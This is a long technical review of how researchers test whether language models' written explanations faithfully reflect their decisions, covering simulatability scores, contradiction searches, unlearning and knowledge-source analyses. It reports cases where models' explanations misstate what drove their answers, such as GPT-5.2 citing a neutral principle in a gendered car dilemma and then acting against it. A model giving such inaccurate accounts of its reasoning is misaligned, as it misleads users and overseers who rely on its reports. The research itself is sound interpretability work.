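Testing an explanation on a counterfactual input largely avoids the problem. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Repeating the answer about eagles would not help the reader predict the answer about penguins, so the explanation has to state a rule that applies to both.

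Chen and colleagues took explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave on a set of yes-or-no questions and had language models write ten follow-up questions for each. People then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each follow-up. Precision, the share of these implied answers that the model gave, ranged from 77% to 84%. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco, but then answered that it was not hard to find pork belly there.

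The measure does respond to an explanation's content. When the researchers forced the models to justify an answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%. Precision was almost uncorrelated with plausibility (0.012), although the people rating plausibility agreed with each other at 0.388. One weakness is the lack of a baseline. An observer with ordinary general knowledge could guess many of the answers without an explanation, so a precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

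### The 2026 study of 18 models

Mayne and colleagues added the missing baseline, using seven datasets. Six contain records about people, with questions about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving, income in the 1994 US census and responses to a bank's marketing. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about whom a car should spare. The researchers turned each record into a short description, for example, of a man in his forties with normal blood pressure and a certain type of chest pain.

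The counterfactual input was another real record that differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Mayne and colleagues preferred real records because artificial edits can create medically inconsistent patients, and because changing one feature at a time can't reveal how features interact. For the moral dilemmas, they paired scenarios that posed the same kind of choice, such as men against women, but involved different groups of people. They took 1,000 pairs from each dataset, 7,000 in all.

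Each of the 18 models answered the original question, explained its answer and separately answered the counterfactual question. Five language models served as predictors: gpt-oss-20b and four of the 18 models (Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash). Each predictor saw the original question, the model's answer to it and the counterfactual question. It then guessed the model's answer to the counterfactual question, once without the explanation and once with it. Because the predictor saw the original answer both times, an explanation that only repeated that answer would have added no information.

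The score is the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.33. Errors fall by a third, from 30 in 100 to 20 in 100. This is a net figure, so the explanations might have corrected 15 predictions and turned 5 correct ones wrong.

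Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. These are the results for five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |

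Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest gain. The gain rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models.

The averages combine tasks with very different gains. The gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where the explanations of all four Gemma 3 models made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the moral dilemmas was −30.4%.

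Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. The name is a little harsh, because an explanation can meet the definition even if all five predictors would have been wrong without it.

However, one of these cases deserves the name. GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, the same principle would again mean continuing straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

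This resembles the hiring example in which GPT-3.5 preferred the female nurse and never mentioned gender, but hidden social bias does not account for most of the misleading explanations. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation differed between the two records, but not when sex, race or age did. Models may be poor at describing how they weigh the features that matter most.

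### Explanations by other models

When a model's answer stayed the same, the predictors wrongly expected it to change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation, and in 12% to 20% with it. This may account for part of the gain, but any text that makes the original answer look well supported might have the same effect, even if it has nothing to do with the model's reasons.

Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table gives the normalized gains for the top models in each family.

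| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanation helped predict its behavior better than another model's explanation did, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's cited low pay, an entry-level job, age and education. The two models disagreed about a similar employee who had more education and had worked there longer. All five predictors were right when they had the model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

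Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, which someone who saw only their inputs and outputs would lack. A model's own explanations have a consistent advantage, but another model's explanations still provided 88% to 95% of the gain. The rest may not require introspection either. If a model generally treats a short time in the job as a warning sign, that tendency could shape both its explanation and its next answer, even if the explanation doesn't draw on any record of how the model reached its first answer.

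A later experiment found no such advantage. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior and each other's. Each model predicted its own behavior no better than the other model did. The models were small and made yes-or-no predictions instead of writing explanations, so the result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it makes it less certain that models have privileged knowledge of themselves.

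### Later measurements

The newest models in the study by Mayne and colleagues came out in late 2025. Later measurements on other tasks gave less encouraging results.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested three small open models on 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passages. GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to the second question with and without the model's explanation for the first. Explanations written after the answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by only 3 to 4 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24.

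The larger figure may partly reflect leakage. In one example, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning given to the predictor already includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention that office. Much of the useful information also wasn't specific to one model. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

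How much an explanation helps also depends on how strong the predictor is. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the two strongest predictors gained about 5 points of accuracy from explanations, and the other three gained 11 or 12. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent investigate odd model behavior in ordinary conversations by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". When they trained models to write such explanations of their own behavior, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

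A predictor may also barely use the explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave language models explanations of a classifier's decisions on some texts and asked them to predict its labels for new ones. The classifier had labeled half of the new texts wrongly, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. With only a description of the task and the names of the labels, predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier. Explanations added little to these scores. For one set of biographies, the average score was 0.712 whether the explanation gave teeth and dentistry as signs of the label "dentist" or gave professors and scholarship as signs against it.

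Replacing the labels with neutral names such as "Class 0" stops predictors from solving the task directly, but it reintroduces leakage. An "explanation" that only reveals that Class 0 means "surgeon" then beats every other method that explains decisions through concepts. Testing on new inputs therefore avoids leakage only if the predictors already know what the labels mean.

### Does good prediction mean a faithful explanation?

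Mayne and colleagues treat NSG as a measure of faithfulness and describe a score of 1 as perfectly faithful, which is a stronger claim than prediction can support. The word-matching classifier's sentence could score 1 even though the classifier never uses the fact stated in the sentence, unless the counterfactuals include a case like the men talking about a race.

The swapped explanations raise the same doubt. Explanations from other models provided most of the gain, even though Claude's explanation cannot be a report of how GPT-5.2 reached its answer. These explanations may still be accurate, since models trained on similar text may weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways. But then they help predict the model's answers because the models are alike, and a model's own explanation could help for much the same reason.

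Karvonen and colleagues more narrowly treat an explanation as a testable statement about the model's behavior, not as an account of its internal computation. That may be enough for many uses. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This policy would be silly, but a user who had an accurate statement of it would know where the model refuses too much or too little.

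Researchers have to look inside the model to learn about the mechanism. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to report whether its answer would change if a hint were removed, while keeping its other behavior close to the original. They then copied internal activity from one input to another at many points in the network. The effects on the answer and on the report correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 for a version trained without the behavior constraint. This is much better evidence than prediction alone that the report and the answer depend on the same internal activity. However, it concerns a report on a single hint, not a full explanation in sentences.

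An explanation can also be faithful without helping readers predict the model. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's weights describe its workings perfectly, but no reader could use them to predict anything. Randomness also limits prediction, because some models answer the same question differently on different attempts. Mayne and colleagues estimate that even an observer who always knew the most likely answer would reach a gain of only 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose measured gain was 35.6%.

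A prediction can also fail because the observer doesn't know one of the model's beliefs. Chen and colleagues used several worked examples for generating follow-up questions. In one, the original question is whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a single pea on it. The answer is no, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. A bill weighs about 1 gram, so the observer expects "yes". But a model with the false belief that the bill weighs 2 grams would answer "no", even if it compared weights exactly as its explanation described.

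Mayne and colleagues cite this example as a reason to keep counterfactuals close to the original input. Doing so reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since an explanation that cites a patient's age may not show what the model would conclude from high cholesterol. As they let the records differ in more features, up to five, the gain for Qwen3-32B fell steadily.

Asking the model what a dollar bill weighs would help. If it replies "2 grams", the failed prediction is no evidence against the explanation. If it replies "1 gram", the model has apparently not applied either the comparison it described or the weight it just gave. Chen and colleagues considered it too slow and difficult to probe the model's knowledge for every follow-up question, so they told people to use their own knowledge where the explanation left gaps. Their precision scores may therefore count some consistent answers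 as failures.

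## Grounding: does the model use the knowledge stated?

If a model treats a dollar bill as weighing 2 grams, its explanation can describe the comparison accurately and still state a false weight. An explanation can also include a correct fact that did not affect the prediction. Readers who see a background fact in an explanation will probably assume that it is true, that the model holds it in general, and that it affected this prediction. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

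An explanation is grounded only if the facts it states affected the label. A reader can use an encyclopedia to check whether a stated fact is true, without access to the model. A model holds the fact if it treats it as true however the question is worded and whatever the input. To find out whether the fact affected the label, someone has to remove or change it and check whether the label changes.

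These claims are easy to confuse. In the talk where they ask for world knowledge, Majumder and colleagues also describe an explanation as grounded in background knowledge "that the model believes", and they call this knowledge pivotal for constructing the explanation. But a fact can be pivotal for writing an explanation without having affected the label.

### A helmet and a nurse

Suppose a classifier has learned that cyclists in a race need helmets. It states this fact whenever prompted for it, and it correctly outputs "entailment" when the hypothesis about the two racing men is "The men have helmets on". For the original hypothesis, "People are riding bikes", it also outputs "entailment", but its explanation is "A bicycle race needs a helmet." Although this fact is true (at least for organized races) and the classifier has learned it, deleting it from the classifier would not change the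 label, because the label was based on the bikes. The irrelevance is obvious here, but it would be much harder to notice in a medical explanation with six correct facts, only two of which affected the diagnosis.

Suppose a classifier infers "a woman" from "a nurse". Given the premise "A nurse is reading a chart" and the hypothesis "A woman is reading a chart", it answers "entailment", although the right label is "neutral". It makes the same inference about every nurse, and it switches to "neutral" when the premise has "person" instead of "nurse". So the classifier has learned the false rule that every nurse is a woman, and it used that rule to choose the label.

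A faithful explanation of this prediction has to state the falsehood, such as "A nurse is a woman." A rule that explanations may contain only true facts would forbid that explanation. "Most nurses are women" is true in many countries, but it doesn't support the label, and the classifier didn't apply the qualifier "most". If a developer trained the classifier to avoid false statements, it might learn to write the milder sentence while its labels stayed just as biased, and its explanations would then hide the bias they should reveal.

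An explanation can be true but unfaithful even when the label is right. The premise "A nurse is tying her shoelaces" entails "A woman is tying her shoelaces" because "her" shows that the nurse is a woman. An explanation that mentions "her" would be true and convincing, and would probably resemble the gold explanation. But it would be unfaithful, because this classifier would still answer "entailment" if the premise had "his". Anyone who graded explanations by reading them would prefer this explanation to a faithful one.

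| Classifier | Fact in the explanation | True? | Held? | Used for this label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons soundly | A bicycle race requires bikes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cites an irrelevant fact | A bicycle race needs a helmet | Yes | Yes | No |
| Matches "bicycle" with "bikes" | A bicycle race requires bikes | Yes | No | No |
| Treats all nurses as women | A nurse is a woman | No | Yes | Yes |

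### Should explanations state background knowledge at all?

Majumder and colleagues observe that generated explanations often lack background knowledge. They suggest that the explanation may be unfaithful, or that the model may not have used the necessary knowledge. This reasoning rests on an argument with three premises.

1. In tasks such as natural language inference, the input does not settle the label without some general fact.
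2. A classifier that reaches the right label therefore uses such a fact.
3. A faithful explanation reports what made a difference to the prediction.

A faithful explanation of a correct label therefore states the fact. This assumes that the input alone does not determine the label, which is true for these tasks, as the question about eating a hamburger with friends showed.

There is also some direct evidence that models use facts they don't write down. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced which internal features of a language model influenced which others. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". This answer requires identifying the state as Texas, and the tracing showed that a model can take such an intermediate step internally without mentioning it in its output.

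Stating facts that readers already know, such as that men are people, can still be useful, because a reader who knows a fact doesn't know whether the *model* used it. In the example of the nurse and her shoelaces, a reader left to fill the gap would assume the model relied on "her" and overlook the bias. There has to be a limit, though, because the list of facts behind even a simple label has no clear end. It could include that bikes are for riding, that a race involves moving, and that two men are more than one person. It seems sensible to include a fact if the label depends on it and the reader couldn't safely assume that the model has it.

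The more serious objection is that a classifier may get the right label from a statistical cue, such as by answering "entailment" whenever it sees "people", so a right label doesn't show that it used any such fact. To test how far such cues go, Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, trained two networks that saw only the hypothesis, one to predict the label and the other to write an explanation. On the first 100 test pairs, the label network got 66 right, but the explanations scored only 6.83 out of 100 for correctness. Camburu concludes that a network deserves more trust if its explanations are correct as well as its labels.

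That conclusion goes a little too far. The experiment shows that cues alone rarely produce a good explanation, but the network writing the explanations was not given the premise, so it usually couldn't name what the hypothesis should be compared with. A network given both sentences could take its label from the word "people" and its explanation from the race, so a good explanation can still accompany a label that came from a cue.

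An explanation should therefore state the facts that the model used, or the cue if it used one instead. If every explanation had to include background knowledge, a classifier that relied on a cue would have to state knowledge it had not used.

It is sometimes hard to distinguish relying on a cue from knowing a fact. A network may represent the fact that bicycle races require bikes only as a strong association between "bicycle race" and "riding bikes". The test is how the network behaves when the association and the fact support different answers, as they do when the men only talk about a race. By this test, a model can know a fact to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how many such cases it gets right.

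### Explanations that contradict each other

If a model holds a fact, its explanations should not contradict that fact elsewhere. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, tested this by looking for pairs of inputs that led one model to give contradictory explanations. For example, a model's explanation for one answer about a picture might mention a dog, while its explanation for another answer about the same picture states that there is no dog.

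They tested the most accurate explanation network from the e-SNLI project, which generated an explanation from the premise and hypothesis and then predicted a label from that explanation alone. The search kept the premise fixed and varied the hypothesis.

1. Train a second network to work backward. It receives a premise and an explanation, and it writes a hypothesis that would fit them.
2. Take an explanation that the model has given and write statements that contradict it. One way is to delete "not". Another is to move its content into a template that belongs to a different label, so that "Dog is a type of animal" becomes "dog is not animal" or "not every dog is animal".
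3. Give each contradictory statement to the backward network, together with the original premise, to get a new hypothesis.
4. Run the model on the premise and the new hypothesis. If its explanation exactly matches a statement on the list of contradictions, count the pair.

In one case, the premise was that a guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted "entailment" and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it predicted "contradiction" and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside." With other premises, it generated both the claim that a family is a group of people and the claim that a family is not.

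The search produced 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations from the 9,824 pairs in the SNLI test set. After removing duplicates, Camburu and colleagues had 540. They read 100 of these and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic. At that rate, about 443 of the 540 pairs are realistic, or 4.51 per 100 test inputs. Many of the unrealistic hypotheses only repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training."

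This figure has errors in both directions. The search missed every contradiction that the model worded differently from the list. The templates also produce "dog is not the same as animal" as a contradiction of "Dog is a type of animal", although both can be true. The check of 100 pairs assessed whether the hypotheses were realistic, so it would not necessarily have removed such cases.

Contradictions were hard to find without the search. Camburu and colleagues read the explanations for the first 50 test pairs, a sample of 20 that mentioned women and all 16 that mentioned snowboarding, and found no contradictions. The model also handled some tricky pairs well, explaining that not all birds are swans when the hypothesis mentioned a swan, and that a swan is a bird when the researchers swapped the two words. A casual user could easily have concluded that the model's knowledge was stable.

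Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, made the search faster and less dependent on templates. They also added "not" to sentences that lacked it. Using ConceptNet, the database of everyday facts behind CommonsenseQA, they replaced an adjective or adverb with its opposite, or the final noun with an unrelated one, such as "human" with "plant". For CoS-E, they kept the question and the right answer and changed the two wrong answers. The table compares the searches on WT5-base, an explanation model with 220 million parameters.

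| Dataset | Search | Time | Contradictory statements tried | Contradictions found | Test inputs with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Original | 10 days | 24 million | 384 | 2.19% |
| e-SNLI | With ConceptNet | 40 minutes | 88,000 | 1,494 | 12.88% |
| CoS-E | Original | 2.5 days | 5 million | 5 | 0.32% |
| CoS-E | With ConceptNet | 5 minutes | 11,000 | 13 | 0.95% |

The sixfold rise on e-SNLI came entirely from a better search, since the model was the same. A measured rate of contradiction is therefore a lower bound that depends on how thorough the search is, much like the rate of omissions in the tests with inserted words.

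More plausible explanations were not reliably more consistent. On CoS-E, people rated WT5's explanations higher than those of an older system, CAGE (0.55 against 0.43), but the search found contradictions for 0.95% of WT5's inputs and only 0.42% of CAGE's. These percentages are based on a handful of questions. On e-SNLI, NILE's explanations were rated higher than WT5's, and the search found contradictions for fewer of NILE's inputs (3.13% against 12.88%).

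### Supplying the missing fact

Jang and colleagues also tried to reduce the contradictions. For each thing mentioned in the fixed part of the input, they retrieved the highest-scoring ConceptNet fact, turned it into a short sentence and appended it to the input. The score is ConceptNet's weight for the fact multiplied by a factor that favors less common relation types, so that one frequent type doesn't dominate.

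In one example, the premise describes a man riding his dirt bike through the air in the desert. Without extra facts, WT5 labelled "A man is on a motorbike" as entailment, with the explanation "A dirt bike is a motorbike." It labelled "The man is riding a motorbike" as contradiction, with the explanation "A dirt bike is not a motorbike." The retrieved facts were that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, that air has oxygen, and that to desert is a way of leaving. Only the first was useful, but with all three added, the model gave the same correct label and explanation for both statements.

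The new versions of the models resisted 58% of the previously successful attacks, but the overall contradiction rates mostly fell by a smaller proportion. On e-SNLI, the share of inputs with a contradiction fell from 12.88% to 11.45% for WT5 and from 3.13% to 2.42% for NILE. The drop was smaller partly because the change also created new contradictions, which made up on average 20% of the inconsistent cases that remained.

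It is also unclear why the added facts helped. In one successful case, ConceptNet lacked the useful fact, that a dog is not a bird, and instead supplied the fact that a dog is not a cat. Jang and colleagues suggest that the model inferred that dogs differ from other animals. Alternatively, any extra text might shift the model's output enough to make an attack fail. Adding random facts of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

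Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) instead trained models for consistency. In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, they fine-tuned language models on artificial examples whose explanations agreed with each other. Consistency rose by a relative 10.0% on the four datasets used for training and a relative 4.5% on seven others. This could mean that the models' knowledge of the facts is now more stable, or only that they describe the facts more uniformly.

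### Missing knowledge or an unfaithful text?

A contradiction between explanations shows that something is wrong, but not what. Camburu and colleagues give two possible causes, which can occur together. At least one explanation may be unfaithful, or the model may have made at least one decision badly. In their dog example, the model may detect the dog when it processes the picture with one question and miss it with the other. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the fault would be in the model's vision.

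The snowboarding case has the same two possible interpretations. The network may lack consistent knowledge of where snowboarding happens, so its answer changes with the hypothesis. Or some cue in the wording may have led it to a label, and it produced the sentence about snowboarding to fit that label.

The first reading is more likely than usual for that network because it chose the label from the explanation alone. The false sentence therefore did produce the wrong label, though a cue could still have influenced which sentence the network wrote. WT5 writes its label before its explanation, so its statement that a dirt bike is not a motorbike may only justify a label it had already chosen.

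Asking the model directly about the fact would provide more evidence. If its answer to "Is a dirt bike a motorbike?" changes with the wording, it doesn't hold the fact. If it always answers yes, but its explanation for a "contradiction" label contradicts the fact, the explanation is probably wrong about what the model used.

Language models that can answer open questions make this practical. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) generates such questions automatically. It breaks the original question and the explanation into short statements, each with a subject, a verb phrase and an object, and turns them into yes-or-no questions, each paired with the answer the explanation implies.

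In one example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner is donating items for auction and a Sikh guest is handing out flyers. Asked who is giving, the model Flan-UL2 wrote that the Jewish guest was giving items and the Sikh guest was giving information, and then chose the Sikh guest. A follow-up question is whether donating items is giving. Only "no" would be consistent with the model's choice, and if it answers "yes", missing knowledge doesn't explain that choice.

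Writing good follow-up questions was difficult. Villa and colleagues tested variants of the system on 20 starting questions. In the best variant, 45.0% of attempts received full marks from at least two of three judges, compared with 38.3% for a language model working alone. The best variant failed to produce a usable question and answer in 30.0% of attempts.

*Language Models with Rationality* (2023) applies a similar check to whole arguments. In one case, a model labeled two statements true and labeled the inference from them to a third statement valid, but labeled the third statement false. Any explanation that derived the third statement from the other two would have been unfaithful to those labels. The paper proposes adding a separate reasoning program that selects a consistent set of statements and bases the answer on them. The selected statements faithfully explain the combined system's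 answer, but not how the language model produced its labels.

A model can contradict itself by changing its argument while its facts stay the same. For example, it might compare two places by one geographical standard in one answer and by another in the next. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines pairs of questions that reverse a comparison, where a model contradicts itself by giving the same answer to both. Among the eight models with at least 30 such pairs each, the median model switched arguments without any inconsistency in the facts in 18% of pairs. Supplying facts could not have fixed these contradictions. The share rises to 45% when pairs with both problems are included.

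The absence of contradictions is weak evidence too. The classifier that treats all nurses as women never contradicts itself, and neither does one that always states that a bicycle race requires bikes but chooses its labels by matching words. Consistent explanations are evidence that the model encodes what they state, but they don't show that the statements are true or affected the label.

### Erasing a stated fact from the model

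The most direct way to test whether a fact made a difference is to remove it. Removing it is easy if the fact is in the prompt, or if the system receives its facts as a separate input, as RExC does. But the fact may also be stored in the model's weights, so a researcher has to erase it there too.

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, erased facts from the weights. A language model first answered a multiple-choice question both directly and with a chain of thought, and they kept the cases where the two answers agreed. They split the chain into sentences. For each sentence, they retrained a copy of the model so that its content words became less likely, while keeping the copy's output on other sentences about the same. Then they asked the altered copy for a direct answer, without any reasoning. The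 effect of a sentence is

effect = p(original answer, original model) − p(original answer, altered model)

The formula has the same form as comprehensiveness, except that the deletion is from the model instead of the input.

Four open models with up to 8 billion parameters answered four sets of questions. Depending on the model and the set, erasing at least one sentence through retraining changed the answer in 22% to 71% of cases. Planting a mistake in the written reasoning, without changing the weights, changed fewer answers in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. The researchers checked that the retraining had not simply broken the models. About 95% or more of the answers to other questions from the same set stayed the same, and scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

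A changed answer is fairly strong evidence that the model used what the sentence states, but an unchanged answer is inconclusive. The erasure may have failed, since the erased sentence lost only 19% to 72% of its probability on average. The model may also have had another good way to reach the answer, or it may not have used the sentence at all. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as lower bounds.

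The bound applies to whole chains, though, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* formally defines a chain as faithful if even one of its sentences changes the answer. An explanation with one relevant fact and four irrelevant ones would pass. Some sentences also simply state the answer, and making those words less likely could lower the answer's probability whatever the model's reasons were. The effects of individual sentences are more informative than the pass rate.

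Participants' ratings of how well a sentence supported the model's answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the sentence's measured effect. So readers are poor judges of which stated facts made a difference, even when they can see the whole chain of reasoning.

### Knowledge from the weights and from the prompt

Erasure tests one sentence at a time and requires retraining for each. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2025; revised 2026) instead measures how much each word of an explanation draws on parametric knowledge, which is stored in the model's weights, and how much it draws on context knowledge, which is given in the prompt.

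One of their prompts states that the Daily Grind Cafe is a popular place to eat lunch out and that everyone brings their own lunch to a potluck party. The question is which action can help a person save money, and the options are to stop eating at the cafe, to attend a potluck party, or "unknown". The prompt doesn't mention that eating out is expensive, so the model has to supply that fact.

The researchers separated the two sources by asking each question under three instructions: ignore the context, consider only the context, or consider the context. Comparing the three answers gives five ways the sources can interact. In the invented examples below, the question is what a rider should bring to a race, and the model's answer from memory is always a helmet.

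| Interaction | Answer from the context | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | A helmet | A helmet |
| Complementary | A raincoat | A helmet and a raincoat |
| Conflicting | A raincoat | Only one of the two |
| Irrelevant | None, since the text is about something else | A helmet |
| Suppression | A helmet | Something else, such as sandals |

Earlier work studied only conflicts between the model's memory and the context, and represented the model's choice as a position along a single direction in its internal activity. One number can't describe the other cases. For example, if the number is memory's contribution minus the context's, it is 0 both when the two make equally large contributions and when neither contributes anything. Islam and colleagues therefore used two directions at right angles, one for memory and one for the context.

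At each word, a layer of the model holds a long list of numbers, h. Let u_p and u_c be the directions for parametric and context knowledge, each of length 1. The size of h along each direction is

p = |u_p · h| and c = |u_c · h|

and the shares are

parametric share = p / (p + c)

context share = c / (p + c)

If p is 3 and c is 2, the parametric share is 0.6. To find the directions u_p and u_c, the researchers copied internal activity between runs with different instructions. They adjusted u_p until replacing only the part of h along u_p made the model answer from memory. They adjusted u_c in the same way to make the model answer from the context.

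Because the formula uses absolute values, it can't distinguish a strong push toward a source from a strong push away from it. It also gives every word two shares that add up to 1, even a word such as "the", for which p and c may both be tiny.

Islam and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets. The final answer aligned more with the context direction when the context conflicted with the model's parametric knowledge, and more with the parametric direction when the two agreed. Explanations typically began with a higher context share and then drew on both sources, with a slight lean toward parametric knowledge. The balance fluctuated more in long explanations. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the parametric component of the answer on three of the four question sets.

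They also looked at hallucinations, meaning statements that the supplied text doesn't support. Two collections contained responses by Llama 3.1 8B in which people had marked such passages. On average, responses with hallucinations relied slightly more on parametric knowledge. In the larger collection, the average parametric share was 0.54 for responses with hallucinations and 0.51 for those without.

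To check whether this lean contributes to hallucination, they changed it while the model regenerated 450 responses. They set the parametric component to 2.1 and the context component to 1.94, roughly the averages for responses without hallucinations. A larger language model judged the results.

| Change | Responses with hallucinations, out of 450 |
|---|---|
| None | 243 |
| Context component raised | 221 |
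| Parametric component lowered | 202 |
| Both | 193 |

Both changes together removed 50 of the 243 hallucinations, or about a fifth. Because the researchers intervened in the model's activity instead of only observing it, this is decent evidence that the balance between the sources affects hallucination. An earlier method that adjusts other parts of the network had achieved a net improvement in 73 of 450 responses, and Islam and colleagues conclude that the parametric direction is neither the only nor a complete cause of hallucination.

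They acknowledge several other limits. The true directions may not be at right angles, a third direction might be needed, and the method assumes contributions simply add up. They tested the five interactions only on question answering and did not investigate what makes a model shift from relying on the context to relying on its memory.

A good explanation can have a high parametric share. Material from memory is suspect in a summary of a document, but nothing in the bicycle pair states that a race requires bikes, so a good explanation of that label has to draw on the model's memory. The shares identify only the source of the knowledge, not its content. A share of 0.6 at the word "requires" could mean the model recalled that bicycle races require bikes or that they require helmets.

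## Explaining before, with or after the prediction

These tests all examine a finished system. A builder can also try to tie the explanation to the prediction when designing the system, by choosing the order in which it produces them. The order limits what each can depend on. In the table below, each arrow points from a step's input to its output.

| Design | Steps | What the explanation can depend on | Can the label depend on the explanation? |
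|---|---|---|---|
| Predict, then explain | input → label; input + label → explanation | The input and the label | No |
| Explain, then predict from the explanation alone | input → explanation → label | The input | Yes, and on nothing else |
| Explain, then predict with the input in view | input → explanation; input + explanation → label | The input | Yes, but it need not |
| Joint prediction | input → label and explanation, from one network | The input and the computation behind the label | Only if the explanation comes first |
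| One explanation per label | input → an explanation for each label → choice of label | The input and the label it has to support | Yes |
| Wording a measurement | input → label; measured influences → explanation | The label and the measured influences | No |
| Shared reasoning | input → reasoning; input + reasoning → label; input + reasoning → explanation | The input and the reasoning | No |

For the bicycle pair, a system that predicts before explaining gives its explainer the premise, the hypothesis and the label "entailment". The explainer can write "Competing in a bicycle race requires men riding bikes", but its input doesn't show whether the classifier used the race or only the word "people". A system that predicts from the explanation alone has to infer "entailment" from that sentence, without the premise or the hypothesis, so its label at least depends on text the reader also sees.

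Sun describes three of these designs with probabilities. With x for the input, ŷ for the label and z for the explanation, they amount to:

predict, then explain: p(ŷ | x) × p(z | x, ŷ)

explain, then predict: p(z | x) × p(ŷ | x, z)

joint: p(z, ŷ | x)

Any joint distribution can be factored in either of the first two ways, so the formulas don't show whether one network both predicts and explains, or what the two tasks share. The x in the last factor of the second line lets the model predict the label directly from the input and ignore the explanation. Only a design without that x forces the label to depend on the explanation.

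### The 2018 comparison and a later rerun

Camburu and colleagues built a model for each order on the same base network, which turns each sentence into a long list of numbers. In the model that predicted first, a classifier chose the label from these numbers, and a text generator received the same numbers, with the label as its first word. In the model that explained first, one network wrote an explanation from the two sentences, and a separately trained network predicted the label from that explanation.

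| Design | Correct labels | Correct explanations, where the label was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, then explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

The base network scored 84.01% without explanations. Explaining after the prediction hardly lowered accuracy, while explaining first lowered it by about two points. Camburu and colleagues concluded that accepting this small loss allowed more trust that a correct label came from the right reasons.

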